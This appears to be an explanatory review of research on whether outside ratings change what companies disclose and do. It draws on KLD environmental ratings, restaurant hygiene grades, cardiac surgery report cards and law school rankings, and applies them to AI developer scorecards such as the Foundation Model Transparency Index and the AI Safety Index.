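# Do Outside Ratings Change What Companies Disclose and Do? Evidence from Environmental Ratings and AI Developer Scorecards

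## What outside ratings measure and how they could change a firm

An outside rating is a score, grade or ranking of a company, published by an organisation (the rater) that the company does not control. Credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, are the best-known kind. Since the 1990s investors have also bought ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records, and since 2023 academics and non-profits have published scores for the developers of advanced AI. A scorecard is a set of ratings that compares several companies on the same questions.

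Ratings exist because a company knows more about itself than outsiders do. The managers of a chemical plant know what it emits, and an AI developer knows which safety tests it skipped before a release. In theory, this gap could close without a rater, through a process economists call unraveling. If companies can prove their quality cheaply, and outsiders treat silence as a bad sign, the best company discloses its quality. The average quality of the remaining companies then falls, so the next best gains by disclosing too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a 2010 review of the research, Dranove and Jin take it as given that unraveling often fails to happen, and ask why. Proof may be expensive, or outsiders may not notice that a company is silent. A rater can help with the second problem by showing one company's silence beside its competitors'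 answers.

Researchers disagree about whether companies then change. Some hold that a poor rating pushes a company to improve, and others that companies mostly learn to manage the score. A more basic complaint is that raters contradict one another so often that a company could not follow them even if it wanted to.

Much of the evidence concerns four raters or scorecards. KLD, a US firm that began rating companies around 1990 for socially minded investors, listed each company's environmental "strengths" (such as recycling) and "concerns" (such as hazardous waste). MSCI, the index and data company that later absorbed KLD, sells investors ESG ratings from AAA to CCC. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), led by university researchers, scores AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.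 The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. A panel of outside experts gives AI developers letter grades.

### How a rating is built

Nobody can measure "transparency" or "safety" directly. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced the FMTI, divides transparency into many small indicators that a scorer can decide one at a time, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. After choosing indicators and companies, the rater gathers evidence, scores each company on each indicator, combines the scores using weights, and publishes the results.

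*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took a year to produce. Its team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 wrote their own reports, answering each of the 100 indicators. The team compiled the other six reports from public material such as company websites and technical papers, with an AI agent running a parallel search. The team also went back to companies to clarify their practices before settling the scores.

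The AI Safety Index depends much more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). Seven experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain results into an overall grade. It set no fixed weights for the indicators inside a domain, so each expert decided how much each indicator counted.

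A rating can give some topics more weight than others even if the rater sets no weights. Each FMTI indicator is worth one point, but nine of the 100 indicators concern computing resources and three concern accountability, so computing counts for three times as much. In the AI Safety Index, the domain on existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems) has four indicators and the domain on information sharing has ten. If an expert weighed the indicators within each domain evenly, each existential safety indicator would be worth 1/24 of the overall grade and each information sharing indicator would be worth 1/60. These choices are defensible, but a company that wants a better grade for little effort has reason to study them.

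### Where the evidence comes from

Raters can use data that companies must report by law. The main example is the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a US government register created under a 1986 act of Congress. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) explains that facilities in covered industries with more than ten employees must report their annual releases of any of some 650 chemicals that they handle above a threshold amount. Companies still produce the figures themselves, but they risk a fine if they report false ones, because the Environmental Protection Agency inspects sites and enforces the reporting rules.

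Company statements and survey answers are cheaper to gather and easier to slant. Five of nine companies returned the Future of Life Institute's 35-question survey, and the institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that says little. It does not grade spending on the security of model weights (the files that make up a trained model), because companies rarely disclose it.

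Finally, a rater can run its own tests, by sampling a river below a factory or by feeding a model dangerous requests and counting how many it refuses. A company can prepare for a test, but it cannot report whatever result it wants. The drawbacks are cost and access, and a test of a model cannot show, for instance, whether the safety team has the power to stop a release. The AI Safety Index uses results from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) run by groups such as Stanford University and the Center for AI Safety, and includes no tests run by the institute itself.

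Most ratings mix these sources. According to Sharkey and Bromley, KLD's analysts drew on regulatory filings, corporate reports, the press, government and campaign groups, and conversations with managers, then used their own judgement on matters such as how serious a lawsuit was.

### Disclosure, conduct and score

After a rating comes out, a company may disclose more, behave better, or score higher, and any of these can happen without the others. For example, an AI developer that publishes its existing whistleblower policy has changed its disclosure. If it stops punishing employees who raise concerns, it has changed its conduct, whether or not it tells anyone. Either change may or may not raise its score.

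A company's score can change even when its disclosures do not. For 2025 the FMTI team replaced or reworked 91 of its 100 indicators, partly to make them stricter, so a developer's score may have dropped since the previous edition even if it withdrew nothing. A developer can also earn some points without disclosing the information in question. Wan and colleagues award some indicators to a developer that says it lacks the figure and names the supplier that has it, so a company that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use without publishing an energy figure. That seems fair if the company really does not know the figure.

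Reactivity is sociologists' term for the tendency of people and organisations to change because someone is measuring them, as US law schools did once a magazine ranked them. It covers both real improvement and gaming, which means raising a score without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. To tell them apart, researchers need a measure of conduct that is independent of the rating. Sharkey and Bromley reason that if companies were gaming KLD, their ratings would improve while their emissions stayed the same. They could check this against the TRI, but AI safety has no comparable register.

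Companies can also game disclosure by revealing relatively harmless impacts so as to look transparent while hiding their true record, which Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) call selective disclosure in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*. In a manuscript version of the study, Marquis and Toffel give the example of an imaginary railroad that produces 27 pollutants and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%. Those 22 account for only 51% of the environmental damage it does. They measure selective disclosure as the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. A rater who asks every company the same questions might partly limit the practice, because the company no longer chooses the list and each omission leaves a blank that competitors may have filled. But if all 27 questions carried equal weight, the railroad would still score 81%.

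### Routes from a rating to a response

Most obviously, a bad rating could lead investors to sell their shares or customers to go elsewhere, and the company would improve to win them back. KLD wrote mainly for socially responsible investors, but Sharkey and Bromley point out that other investors might read a bad environmental rating as a warning of clean-up bills. To show that ratings work this way, a researcher would need evidence that investors or customers left after publication because of the rating, rather than because of the spill or lawsuit behind it. Even that test could miss the effect, since a company might improve before anyone leaves. A better sign would be a larger response from companies that depend heavily on investors or customers who use the rating.

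A poor rating may embarrass a company into changing even if the company loses no money. Toffel's *Shamed and Able* proposes that a poor rating threatens a company's legitimacy, and that the biggest improvements will come from poorly rated companies that can improve cheaply. The Future of Life Institute counts on a similar effect, describing its aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". If embarrassment works, poorly rated companies should change more than unrated companies with equally bad records. Fear of losing investors would produce the same pattern, so showing that embarrassment matters also requires finding companies that respond when they have little money at stake.

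Ratings can also influence companies through regulators, since a poor score may attract an inspector or lawmakers may adopt a rating's indicators. Wan and colleagues report that the first FMTI informed the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress. If fear of regulation drives companies, they should respond most where a regulator has power over them and has taken up the rating, and their changes should follow the progress of the law more closely than the scorecard's publication dates. Sharkey and Bromley leave open whether regulation strengthens or weakens the effect of ratings, since ratings might substitute for regulation and so matter most where rules are weak and companies have more room to improve.

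Ratings of a company's competitors may also change its behavior. The company may try to keep up with its rated rivals, or it may come to see pollution as something that companies like itself are supposed to control. Sharkey and Bromley tested for such effects in 252 US companies between 2000 and 2004 by examining whether a company's toxic emissions fell as KLD rated a larger share of its competitors. They identified competitors by the similarity of the product descriptions in companies' annual filings. Unrated companies are especially informative because they have no grade of their own to defend. But a manager at an unrated company who expects to be rated next year might cut emissions in advance, so a fall in emissions would not show that norms had changed.

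Low scorers can also use a scorecard to find companies to copy. Some ways to cut pollution are cheap and easy to copy. Among the examples that Sharkey and Bromley take from TRI reports, one electrical equipment maker released less copper after it reduced its margin of error in cutting wire from 10% to 7%, and a chemicals firm had supervisors walk the plant every four hours to look for leaks. If low scorers learn from high scorers, they should adopt some of the high scorers' practices after the scorecard is published. The evidence would be stronger if they also adopted useful details that earn no points. If only the parts that earn points spread, companies are probably working from the scoring guide instead of learning from high scorers.

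### Separating the rating from everything else

These patterns mean little without an estimate of what companies would have done unrated. Researchers usually estimate this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose newly rated companies emitted an average of 200 tonnes of a chemical before the rating and 150 after it, a fall of 50. A recession or a better filter might explain that fall. If similar unrated companies went from 180 to 160 tonnes over the same years, a fall of 20, the difference is 50 − 20 = 30 tonnes, which is the part of the fall that the rating might account for.

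The subtraction gives the rating's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rating. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. Poor ratings need extra care, because a company may get one after an unusually bad year, and the next year tends to look better anyway. Peer effects, which Sharkey and Bromley looked for, can make the subtraction understate the rating's effect. If unrated companies cut 5 of their 20 tonnes because they were watching rated rivals, the background fall was 15 tonnes, and the effect on the rated companies was 35 tonnes rather than 30.

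KLD extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest companies in a broad US share index in 2001, and to the other 2,000 in 2003. Companies did not volunteer, and KLD did not pick them for their pollution, so the expansion suited this kind of study. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010), the published version of the "shamed and able" study, is based on it. AI scorecards are harder to study this way. The AI Safety Index covers most of the leading developers at once, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with. The ten developers that the FMTI team contacted in 2025 but did not score had all ignored or declined its invitation, so they are a poor comparison group for companies that agreed to fill in a transparency report.

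## The case that poor ratings make firms improve

Optimists about ratings think many companies pollute more than they need to. Much of the excess would be cheap to cut, but senior managers have no reason to look into it until an outsider publishes a bad rating. The worst polluters should then find it easiest to improve, because they can copy methods their competitors already use, while a company that is already clean would need new technology to get cleaner. If this is right, ratings can do a lot of good even if only the worst polluters respond.

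People who matter to the company also have to read the ratings. Chatterji and Toffel report in their 2008 draft that 15 of the world's top 25 institutional money managers used KLD's research, and that investors had put more than $10 billion into funds based on its ratings. In 2006 KLD downgraded Coca-Cola over its labour and environmental practices in developing countries, and the pension fund TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of Coca-Cola shares. That sale was small relative to Coca-Cola's size, so some of the pressure to improve probably has to come from embarrassment.

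### What happened when KLD rated more companies

KLD had rated the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, since 1991, and it expanded to many smaller companies in 2001 and 2003. Chatterji and Toffel studied 653 companies from 1999 to 2004. All came from two indexes of small and mid-sized US firms and had at least one subsidiary supervised by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The study compared companies that got their first KLD rating during these expansions with companies that went unrated throughout.

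A company's first rating counted as poor if KLD listed at least one environmental concern and no strengths. Every other rating counted as "mixed or good", including a blank one with neither strengths nor concerns. A blank might only mean that KLD had found no information, but the result also held when those companies were left out.

To measure conduct, they added up the pounds of toxic chemicals that each company reported to the TRI each year as production waste, transfers and releases. They then estimated this regression:

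$$Y_{it} = \beta_1 (R_{it} \times P_i) + \beta_2 (R_{it} \times G_i) + \beta_3 X_{it} + \gamma_t + \alpha_i + v_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the logarithm of one plus the pounds that company $i$ reported in year $t$. $R_{it}$ equals 1 in years when KLD rated the company and 0 otherwise. $P_i$ equals 1 if the company's first rating was poor, and $G_i$ equals 1 if it was mixed or good. The product $R_{it} \times P_i$ switches from 0 to 1 when a company receives a poor first rating, so $\beta_1$ measures how much its emissions changed from then on, compared with the change at unrated companies. $\beta_2$ measures the same difference for companies whose first rating was mixed or good.

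$X_{it}$, $\alpha_i$ and $\gamma_t$ control for other explanations. $X_{it}$ contains the company's revenue, assets, number of employees and number of facilities reporting to the TRI, so that a company does not look cleaner just because it sold a factory. $\alpha_i$ is a separate constant for each company that absorbs whatever stays the same about it, such as its location. $\gamma_t$ absorbs whatever affected all the companies in a given year, such as a recession. $v_{it}$ is the error term.

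If the optimistic view is right, $\beta_1$ should be negative and lower than $\beta_2$, and both turned out to be true. The estimate of $\beta_1$ was −0.64, about 15% of a standard deviation in log emissions (p = 0.01, meaning a 1% chance of a gap at least this large if the rating had no effect).

Chatterji and Toffel also counted each company's penalties under nine major federal environmental laws. The penalty rate at poorly rated companies fell 43% relative to the trend at unrated companies. For example, if unrated companies went from 1 penalty a year to 0.9, poorly rated companies that also started at 1 would have ended at about 0.51. This result is valuable because regulators, not the companies, decide when to impose a penalty.

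To test whether companies responded more to poor ratings when improving was cheap, the authors divided each company's emissions by its revenue for 1999 and 2000, before the new ratings began. They called a company less efficient if this ratio was above the median for its industry. Poor ratings had a clear effect on less efficient companies and no detectable effect on more efficient ones. Moving the dividing line from the median to the 40th or 60th percentile made little difference.

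A later 2008 version of the working paper covers 598 companies and adds a split by how heavily the government regulates each industry. The table gives the change in log emissions at poorly rated companies relative to unrated companies of the same kind.

| Companies compared | May 2008 draft (653 companies) | Later 2008 version (598 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.64 | −0.66 |
| Less efficient | −0.74 | −0.77 |
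| More efficient | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |
| Highly regulated industries | – | −1.03 |
| Less regulated industries | – | no detectable effect |

Chatterji and Toffel (2010) predict that poorly rated companies will respond most strongly if they can improve cheaply or expect to gain more by improving. The results for separate groups of companies are suggestive, but a clear effect in one group and an undetectable one in another do not prove that the groups differ. Researchers would need to test the two estimates directly against each other to show that.

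### Doubts about the estimate

The most obvious objection is that poorly rated companies improved only because they were recovering from a bad year. Chatterji and Toffel respond by citing *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009), which found that companies with more KLD concerns had slightly more pollution and more violations in later years too. A concern therefore tends to mark a lasting problem. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a company can pollute more than its peers every year and still have had its own worst year just before KLD started rating it.

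The evidence would be more convincing if it showed the groups moving together for several years before the ratings. The data start in 1999 and the new ratings in 2001, so there is only one earlier change to compare, from 1999 to 2000. Emissions per dollar of sales changed by similar amounts in all the groups, but penalties per dollar of sales were already falling faster at the companies that KLD was about to rate. That difference was no longer detectable once the study excluded seven outlying companies. Excluding them is reasonable, but a single year-to-year change is weak support for the penalty result.

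Companies that KLD never rated may also differ from rated ones in ways the controls miss. Another test therefore used only companies that went from unrated to rated during the study, and the results remained statistically significant.

The study also covers too short a period to show whether the better habits lasted. Its data end in 2004, so companies that KLD added in 2001 have at most four rated years, and those it added in 2003 have two. That is long enough to fix leaks or change how often a plant replaces its chemical baths. Sharkey and Bromley, whose data end in the same year, raise the possibility that the effect wears off as companies get used to the scrutiny.

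Researchers often convert a change in logarithms into a percentage, which would turn the effect of −0.64 into a cut of about 47%. But zero has no logarithm, so studies of toxic emissions often add 1 to every figure first. Chen and Roth (2022) show in *Logs with zeros?* that the percentage reading is then invalid if the factor being studied moves some companies to or from zero emissions.

Suppose one company cuts its emissions from 1,000,000 pounds to 500,000, while another cuts its emissions from 1,000 pounds to none. On the log(1 + pounds) scale, the big company's change is −0.69 and the small company's is −6.9, so the small company counts ten times as much in the average. If the same emissions are measured in metric tonnes, the big company's change is still −0.69, but the small company's is only −0.37. The average change goes from −3.8 to −0.5 only because the unit is different.

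Chen and Roth prove that a researcher could make such an estimate any size by choosing the units. Changing the units by a factor $a$ shifts the estimate by roughly $\log(a)$ times the effect on the share of companies above zero. In the KLD case, if 9% of the poorly rated companies had gone from 1,000 pounds to zero and the rest had not changed, the estimate would have been about −0.62, nearly all of the reported effect. A company could also reach zero in the data without eliminating its emissions, by dropping below the TRI's reporting threshold.

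None of this turns a fall in emissions into a rise, but it does mean that the result can't support a claim such as "poor ratings cut pollution by half". Chatterji and Toffel sensibly describe the effect in standard deviations instead of percentages. Leaving out the zeros would not solve the problem, because the estimate would then describe a different set of companies, as *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) points out. Chen and Roth suggest alternatives such as Poisson regression, which can estimate the change in average emissions as a percentage of the starting average. The penalty result avoids the problem because it comes from a method designed for counts.

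Pounds are also a crude measure of harm. A company can cut its total by using less of a fairly mild chemical without reducing its most dangerous emissions. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how thousands of US plants responded after the EPA added chemicals to the TRI, and found that large firms reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones.

Finally, a company could pollute less because it is doing less. Hong's *The Dark Side of ESG Information* studies a similar expansion by the data company Refinitiv, which extended its ESG ratings to smaller US firms. The newly covered firms cut their investment, which Hong attributes to lower expected cash flows, not to a shift of money into ESG projects. Chatterji and Toffel's controls for revenue, assets and staff should account for much of any such effect in the KLD study.

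### When competitors have ratings too

Sharkey and Bromley come closest to a replication, but their work is not a fully independent check because they used the same KLD expansion and the same emissions register. They compared each company with itself over time, using 854 yearly observations of 252 companies. On average, KLD had rated 26% of a company's competitors in the previous year.

As in the earlier study, poorly rated companies cut emissions more than unrated ones, here by 1.79 on the log scale. But unlike in that study, companies with neutral, mixed or good ratings cut theirs by 2.58, which is not statistically different from the figure for poorly rated companies. The cuts look more like a general effect of being observed than a response to shame, since most of the rated companies had neutral ratings and little to be ashamed of.

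The result could also be partly an artefact of how the study controlled for time. KLD's coverage jumped in 2001 and 2003, and separate controls for each year would have overlapped too closely with the ratings, so Sharkey and Bromley used a straight-line time trend. If something else had cut emissions unusually fast in those years, the trend would not have captured it, and they would have wrongly attributed the extra drop to the ratings.

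Competitors' ratings also seemed to matter. On average, log emissions were 0.068 lower for each extra percentage point in the share of competitors that were rated, but this figure varied widely between settings. The table below shows the change in log emissions per extra point in each setting, calculated by adding the relevant coefficients from Sharkey and Bromley's regressions. Figures in brackets are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

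| Company's own rating | Highly regulated industry | Less regulated industry | More competitive industry | Less competitive industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | −0.295 | (+0.093) | −0.380 | (+0.075) |
| Good, mixed or neutral | −0.119 | −0.093 | −0.116 | −0.076 |
| None | −0.076 | (+0.004) | (−0.014) | (−0.025) |

Companies with better ratings responded to their competitors' ratings whether or not they faced pressure from regulators or rivals, while poorly rated companies responded only under such pressure. Unrated companies in highly regulated industries also responded. Sharkey suggested to Chicago Booth Review (2015) that these companies did not want to fall behind, though after KLD's first expansion they also had good reason to expect to be rated themselves.

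The directions of the estimates in the table are more believable than their sizes. Taken literally, the top left figure means that a ten-point increase in the share of competitors that are rated would cut a poorly rated company's emissions by about 95%. The units problem may partly explain this, because these estimates also use log(1 + pounds) and some companies in the sample reported zero. The small number of observations from poorly rated companies, only about 8% of the 854, probably contributes too.

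However, in competitive industries with an average share of rated competitors, poorly rated companies increased their emissions relative to unrated ones. Sharkey and Bromley acknowledge this and suggest that these companies may have put market success ahead of the environment. The coefficients imply the same pattern in highly regulated industries. In both settings, a poorly rated company emitted less than an unrated one only when KLD had rated nearly half of its competitors. The result for regulated industries is hard to reconcile with Chatterji and Toffel's finding that poor ratings worked best there, and the small number of poorly rated companies makes it hard to know which result to trust.

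Because companies supply the TRI figures themselves, Sharkey and Bromley also looked for signs of false reporting. If companies were inventing their cuts, the reported cuts should be smaller in states where inspectors visit more often. They found no such difference. But the test is weak because it uses inspection rates from 2009 and the state where a company has its headquarters, which may not be where it pollutes.

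The study also checked for gaming and found no sign of it. Between 2001 and 2004, the share of rated companies with good ratings fell from 11.5% to 4.7%, while average log emissions at rated companies fell by two thirds. But KLD's second expansion added many smaller companies between those years, which probably would have lowered average emissions even if no company had changed anything.

### Grades for restaurants and factories

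Governments have published ratings too, but the best-known success among them has since come into doubt. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that grading reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Supporters of simple public grades have cited the figure ever since.

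Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) concluded in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that the finding does not hold up. They extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and added separate data on illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report. The longer records show that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the original study began. Illness in Los Angeles was therefore already falling from an unusual peak. Much of the rest of California had escaped the outbreak, which made it a poor guide to what would have happened in Los Angeles without grades.

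Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title. They still found a marked decline in foodborne illness compared with central and northern California, but no significant decline compared with the rest of Southern California. The original result could still hold if grading in Los Angeles also improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, disputes this explanation. It finds no evidence of an effect after adding just two earlier years of data, including the outbreak's peak in 1994. It also argues that if grades did influence other counties, those counties could not have served as an unaffected comparison group.

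Ho and colleagues make the stronger argument in this exchange. The dispute also matters for the KLD evidence, which has only two years of data from before the ratings. If toxic emissions at the companies KLD rated poorly had peaked around 1999 or 2000, a study with data starting in 1999 could have made the same mistake.

In a more recent and more modest case, San Francisco worked with Yelp to post restaurants' hygiene scores on the site. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting the scores reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A prominent warning on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that carried the warning were less likely to receive a second one. Here, at least, customers' reactions help explain why restaurants would respond to a poor rating. But the warnings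 were based on the city's inspections, so the results cannot distinguish restaurants that became cleaner from those that learned to prepare for inspectors.

Indonesia's environmental agency applied the idea to factories in 1995. Its programme, PROPER, gives each factory a colour, from gold for the best through green, blue and red to black for the worst. Journalists and neighbours can understand a colour without knowing anything about waste water. García, Sterner and Afsah reported in 2007 that factories with poor compliance records responded most, and quickly, and that water pollution fell by about a third. But the agency that assigned the colours was also the regulator. Managers of black-rated factories had reason to fear enforcement as well as their neighbours, and we can't tell from the fall in pollution which fear mattered more.

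### Regulators, money and cheap improvements

The same ambiguity affects the finding that ratings work best in highly regulated industries. The studies of KLD put mining, oil exploration, paper, chemicals, refining, metals and utilities in this group. Companies in these industries may respond because they fear that a poor rating will attract an inspector. But they also have a lot of pollution to cut and already employ people who know how to cut it. If this is why they respond, regulation would matter mainly because it had built up the necessary skills and equipment before the companies were rated. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that policymakers should treat ratings as a complement to regulation and competition, and that advice holds under either explanation.

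A company also needs money and attention to respond to a poor rating. *Board reform versus profits*, which concerns ratings of how companies govern themselves, argues that when a company is doing badly financially, a poor rating can keep it from adopting the practices that the rater promotes. This could help explain why studies of ratings disagree. Poorly rated companies would show improvement in a sample where most were profitable, but might show no change or a decline where most were struggling.

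Chatterji and Toffel inferred that companies with high emissions per dollar of revenue could improve cheaply. That is often a fair assumption, but it weakens their evidence on cheap improvements, since a company may also have high emissions because it owns an old plant that would be very expensive to replace.

Kim, Li and Wu (2026), in *Carbon Offsets*, looked more directly at what companies do when abatement costs are high. A carbon offset is a credit that a company buys to pay for an emission cut somewhere else, such as in a forestry project, and counts against its own emissions. After an ESG downgrade unrelated to their own behaviour, firms that would have found it costly to cut emissions themselves, including firms whose emissions were already low, used more offsets instead. So a company with no cheap improvements left may respond to a poor rating by paying for a claim of improvement.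 Firms without climate-related governance, or with few outsiders checking their climate claims, used more cheap, low-quality credits.

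## The case that firms improve their scores more than their conduct

Buying carbon offsets is one of many ways for a company to look better without changing how it runs its plants. Sceptics think most responses to ratings are of this kind. They argue that looking better usually costs less than being better and that raters struggle to tell the difference, so even an honest manager who cares about pollution will spend most of a limited budget on looking better. If the sceptics are right, scores should rise quickly once a company knows what earns points, especially on items it can satisfy with a document, while accidents, fines and emissions barely change.

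### Law schools and heart surgeons

Much of this view comes from research on US law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed law school administrators and professors about how the rankings had changed their work. They describe two mechanisms behind these changes.

The first mechanism is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Two schools may differ only slightly, partly by chance, and still get different ranks. Applicants then favour the higher-ranked school, and its stronger intake helps it stay ahead the next year. The second is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into a single number. A school that trains public defenders for its own region is then judged by its rank, and its dean has to explain to alumni why it is 90th rather than 80th.

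Some schools moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine did not count at the time. Some gave temporary jobs to their own unemployed graduates, who then counted as employed. The magazine and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules on job placement, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. In an interview about the pair's book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), Sauder doubted that such changes would end the problem, calling it "a continual game".

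The schools also made real changes to how they treated applicants. Many moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. Sauder and Espeland's *The discipline of rankings* examines why schools could not shield their everyday work from the rankings. A rating can change conduct a great deal without improving what the public cares about, because the organisation pursues whatever the formula counts. Interviews are good evidence of what schools did and why, but weaker evidence of how common each tactic was or what the schools would have done without rankings.

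Research on heart surgeons has a comparison group and also measures what happened to the patients. New York began publishing death rates for bypass surgery by hospital in December 1990 and by surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient has information that isn't in a state database.

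Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 with a 12% risk, and the database doesn't distinguish between the two groups. The expected death rate is 4%. If the surgeon replaces ten of the riskier patients with ten safer ones, the expected rate falls to 3%, even though the surgery is no better. In one survey of cardiac surgeons, 63% said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass operations.

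*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 to 1994, using records from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Like earlier studies, it followed everyone who had a bypass, but it also followed about 1.8 million heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Because hospitals have little control over who has a heart attack nearby, this second group should include patients whom surgeons turned away and reveal any harm to them.

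In states with report cards, deaths within a year among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. This apparent benefit coincided with a shift toward healthier patients. Bypass patients' hospital spending in the year before surgery, a rough measure of earlier illness, fell by 4% to 5% relative to other states, while heart attack patients showed no such fall.

Among heart attack patients, deaths did not fall and may have risen slightly. Bypass operations became more common, but only for less sick patients. Sicker patients did worst, as report cards raised their rate of readmission with heart failure by about 2.3 percentage points more than that of healthier patients, on a base of 9.4%.

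Only two states published these report cards, so an unrelated change in either could be mistaken for an effect of the report cards. Dranove and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, once using only nearby states for comparison and once allowing New York and Pennsylvania their own trend. The harm to sicker patients remained both times, though the evidence on costs weakened. They also found a benefit, because more of the sicker heart attack patients ended up in teaching hospitals. Their data cover at most the first four years of the report cards, which gave weak surgeons little time to retrain or stop operating.

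Publicity seems to drive both the gaming and the improvement. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reviews later work and concludes that report cards affect patient selection and quality only when the public can see them. A rater therefore can't expect to remove the temptation to game scores by publicizing them less without also losing the improvement.

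### A model with two kinds of effort

A small model makes the sceptics' reasoning more exact. Suppose a company can raise its score through disclosure, $d$, or through better conduct, $c$, and the rater awards one point for each unit of either. Each point is worth $w$ to the company, perhaps because investors like high scores. Costs are quadratic, so each extra unit costs more than the last, and any given amount of conduct costs four times as much as the same amount of disclosure. The company chooses $d$ and $c$ to maximise

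$$w(d + c) - \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 - \tfrac{4}{2}c^2$$

The company adds disclosure and improves its conduct until the next unit of each costs as much as a point is worth, $w$. The next unit of disclosure costs $d$, so the company stops at $d = w$. The next unit of conduct costs $4c$, so the company stops at $c = w/4$. The score rises by $w + w/4 = 5w/4$, and four fifths of that rise comes from disclosure.

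If $w = 8$, the company adds 8 units of disclosure and 2 of conduct, and its score rises by 10. If the rating matters twice as much, so that $w = 16$, it adds 16 and 4. Disclosure still makes up four fifths of the gain, as the sceptics claim, but the improvement in conduct has doubled, which is compatible with the optimists' claim that pressure improves conduct. The two sides disagree about how much of a higher score reflects better conduct, and about whether that improvement is large enough to matter.

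Now suppose the rater can observe conduct directly and stops giving points for disclosure. The company adds no disclosure, so the whole rise in its score comes from better conduct. But conduct still rises by only 2 units, because each unit costs the company the same and earns the same points as before. To get more, the rater has to move the points it gave for disclosure to conduct. At two points per unit, the company adds 4 units.

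This changes if disclosure and conduct compete for the same people. The engineers who could fix a leak may be busy filling in questionnaires. Adding a term $g \times d \times c$ to the company's costs captures this, since each activity then makes the other more expensive. The company's choices become

$$d = \frac{w(4-g)}{4-g^2}, \qquad c = \frac{w(1-g)}{4-g^2}$$

At $g = 0$ these are the same as before. At $g = 1$ conduct does not improve, because disclosure takes up all the effort. The table shows the results when a point is worth 8.

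| What earns points | Do the two efforts compete? | Added disclosure | Added conduct | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and conduct, one point each | No | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Disclosure and conduct, one point each | Yes ($g = 1$) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Conduct only, one point | Either | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Conduct only, two points | Either | 0 | 4 | 8 |

When effort on disclosure competes with effort on conduct, points for disclosure make conduct worse, and a rater who drops them gets better conduct even without raising the reward for it. Economists call this the multitask problem, after work by Holmström and Milgrom in 1991. How closely real companies resemble the second row is an empirical question. A large firm with a separate sustainability department is probably closer to the first row, and a small one where the same few people do everything may be closer to the second.

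The cost ratio of four is only an illustration. At a ratio of ten, disclosure would supply ten elevenths of the rise. The model also gives disclosure no value in itself, which doesn't suit a scorecard like the FMTI, whose purpose is to get AI developers to disclose more. If disclosure supplied four fifths of the rise in FMTI scores, that would be a success, but the same share would be a problem for a rating that investors take as a measure of how clean or safe a company is.

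### Ways to raise an ESG score

A higher ESG score has some value to a company. Carrillo, Naranjo and colleagues (2023) found in *Greenwashing Temptations* that fund ownership tends to grow after a rating rises and shrink after it falls. Publishing a policy is probably the cheapest way to raise a score. In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2026) examined how much such documents count toward scores, using data on 9,130 listed companies in 77 countries from 2003 to 2022. They sorted more than 150 measures into two groups. "Aspirations" covered reports, policies, procedures and targets, and "performance" covered controversies and outcomes such as emissions and injuries.

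To avoid having to weigh injuries against carbon emissions, the study compared companies within an industry two at a time. One company beat another only if it was at least as good on every relevant measure and better on at least one. A company's score was based on its wins minus its losses. In a check against US government data, companies with higher toxic releases had lower performance scores, but aspiration scores were unrelated to them.

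They then looked at which of the two scores went with higher ESG ratings. The table shows how much the rating differs, in standard deviations, when the aspiration or performance score is one standard deviation higher, before adding controls.

| Rater | Higher aspirations | Higher performance |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI | +0.39 | no clear relation |
| FTSE | +0.55 | no clear relation |
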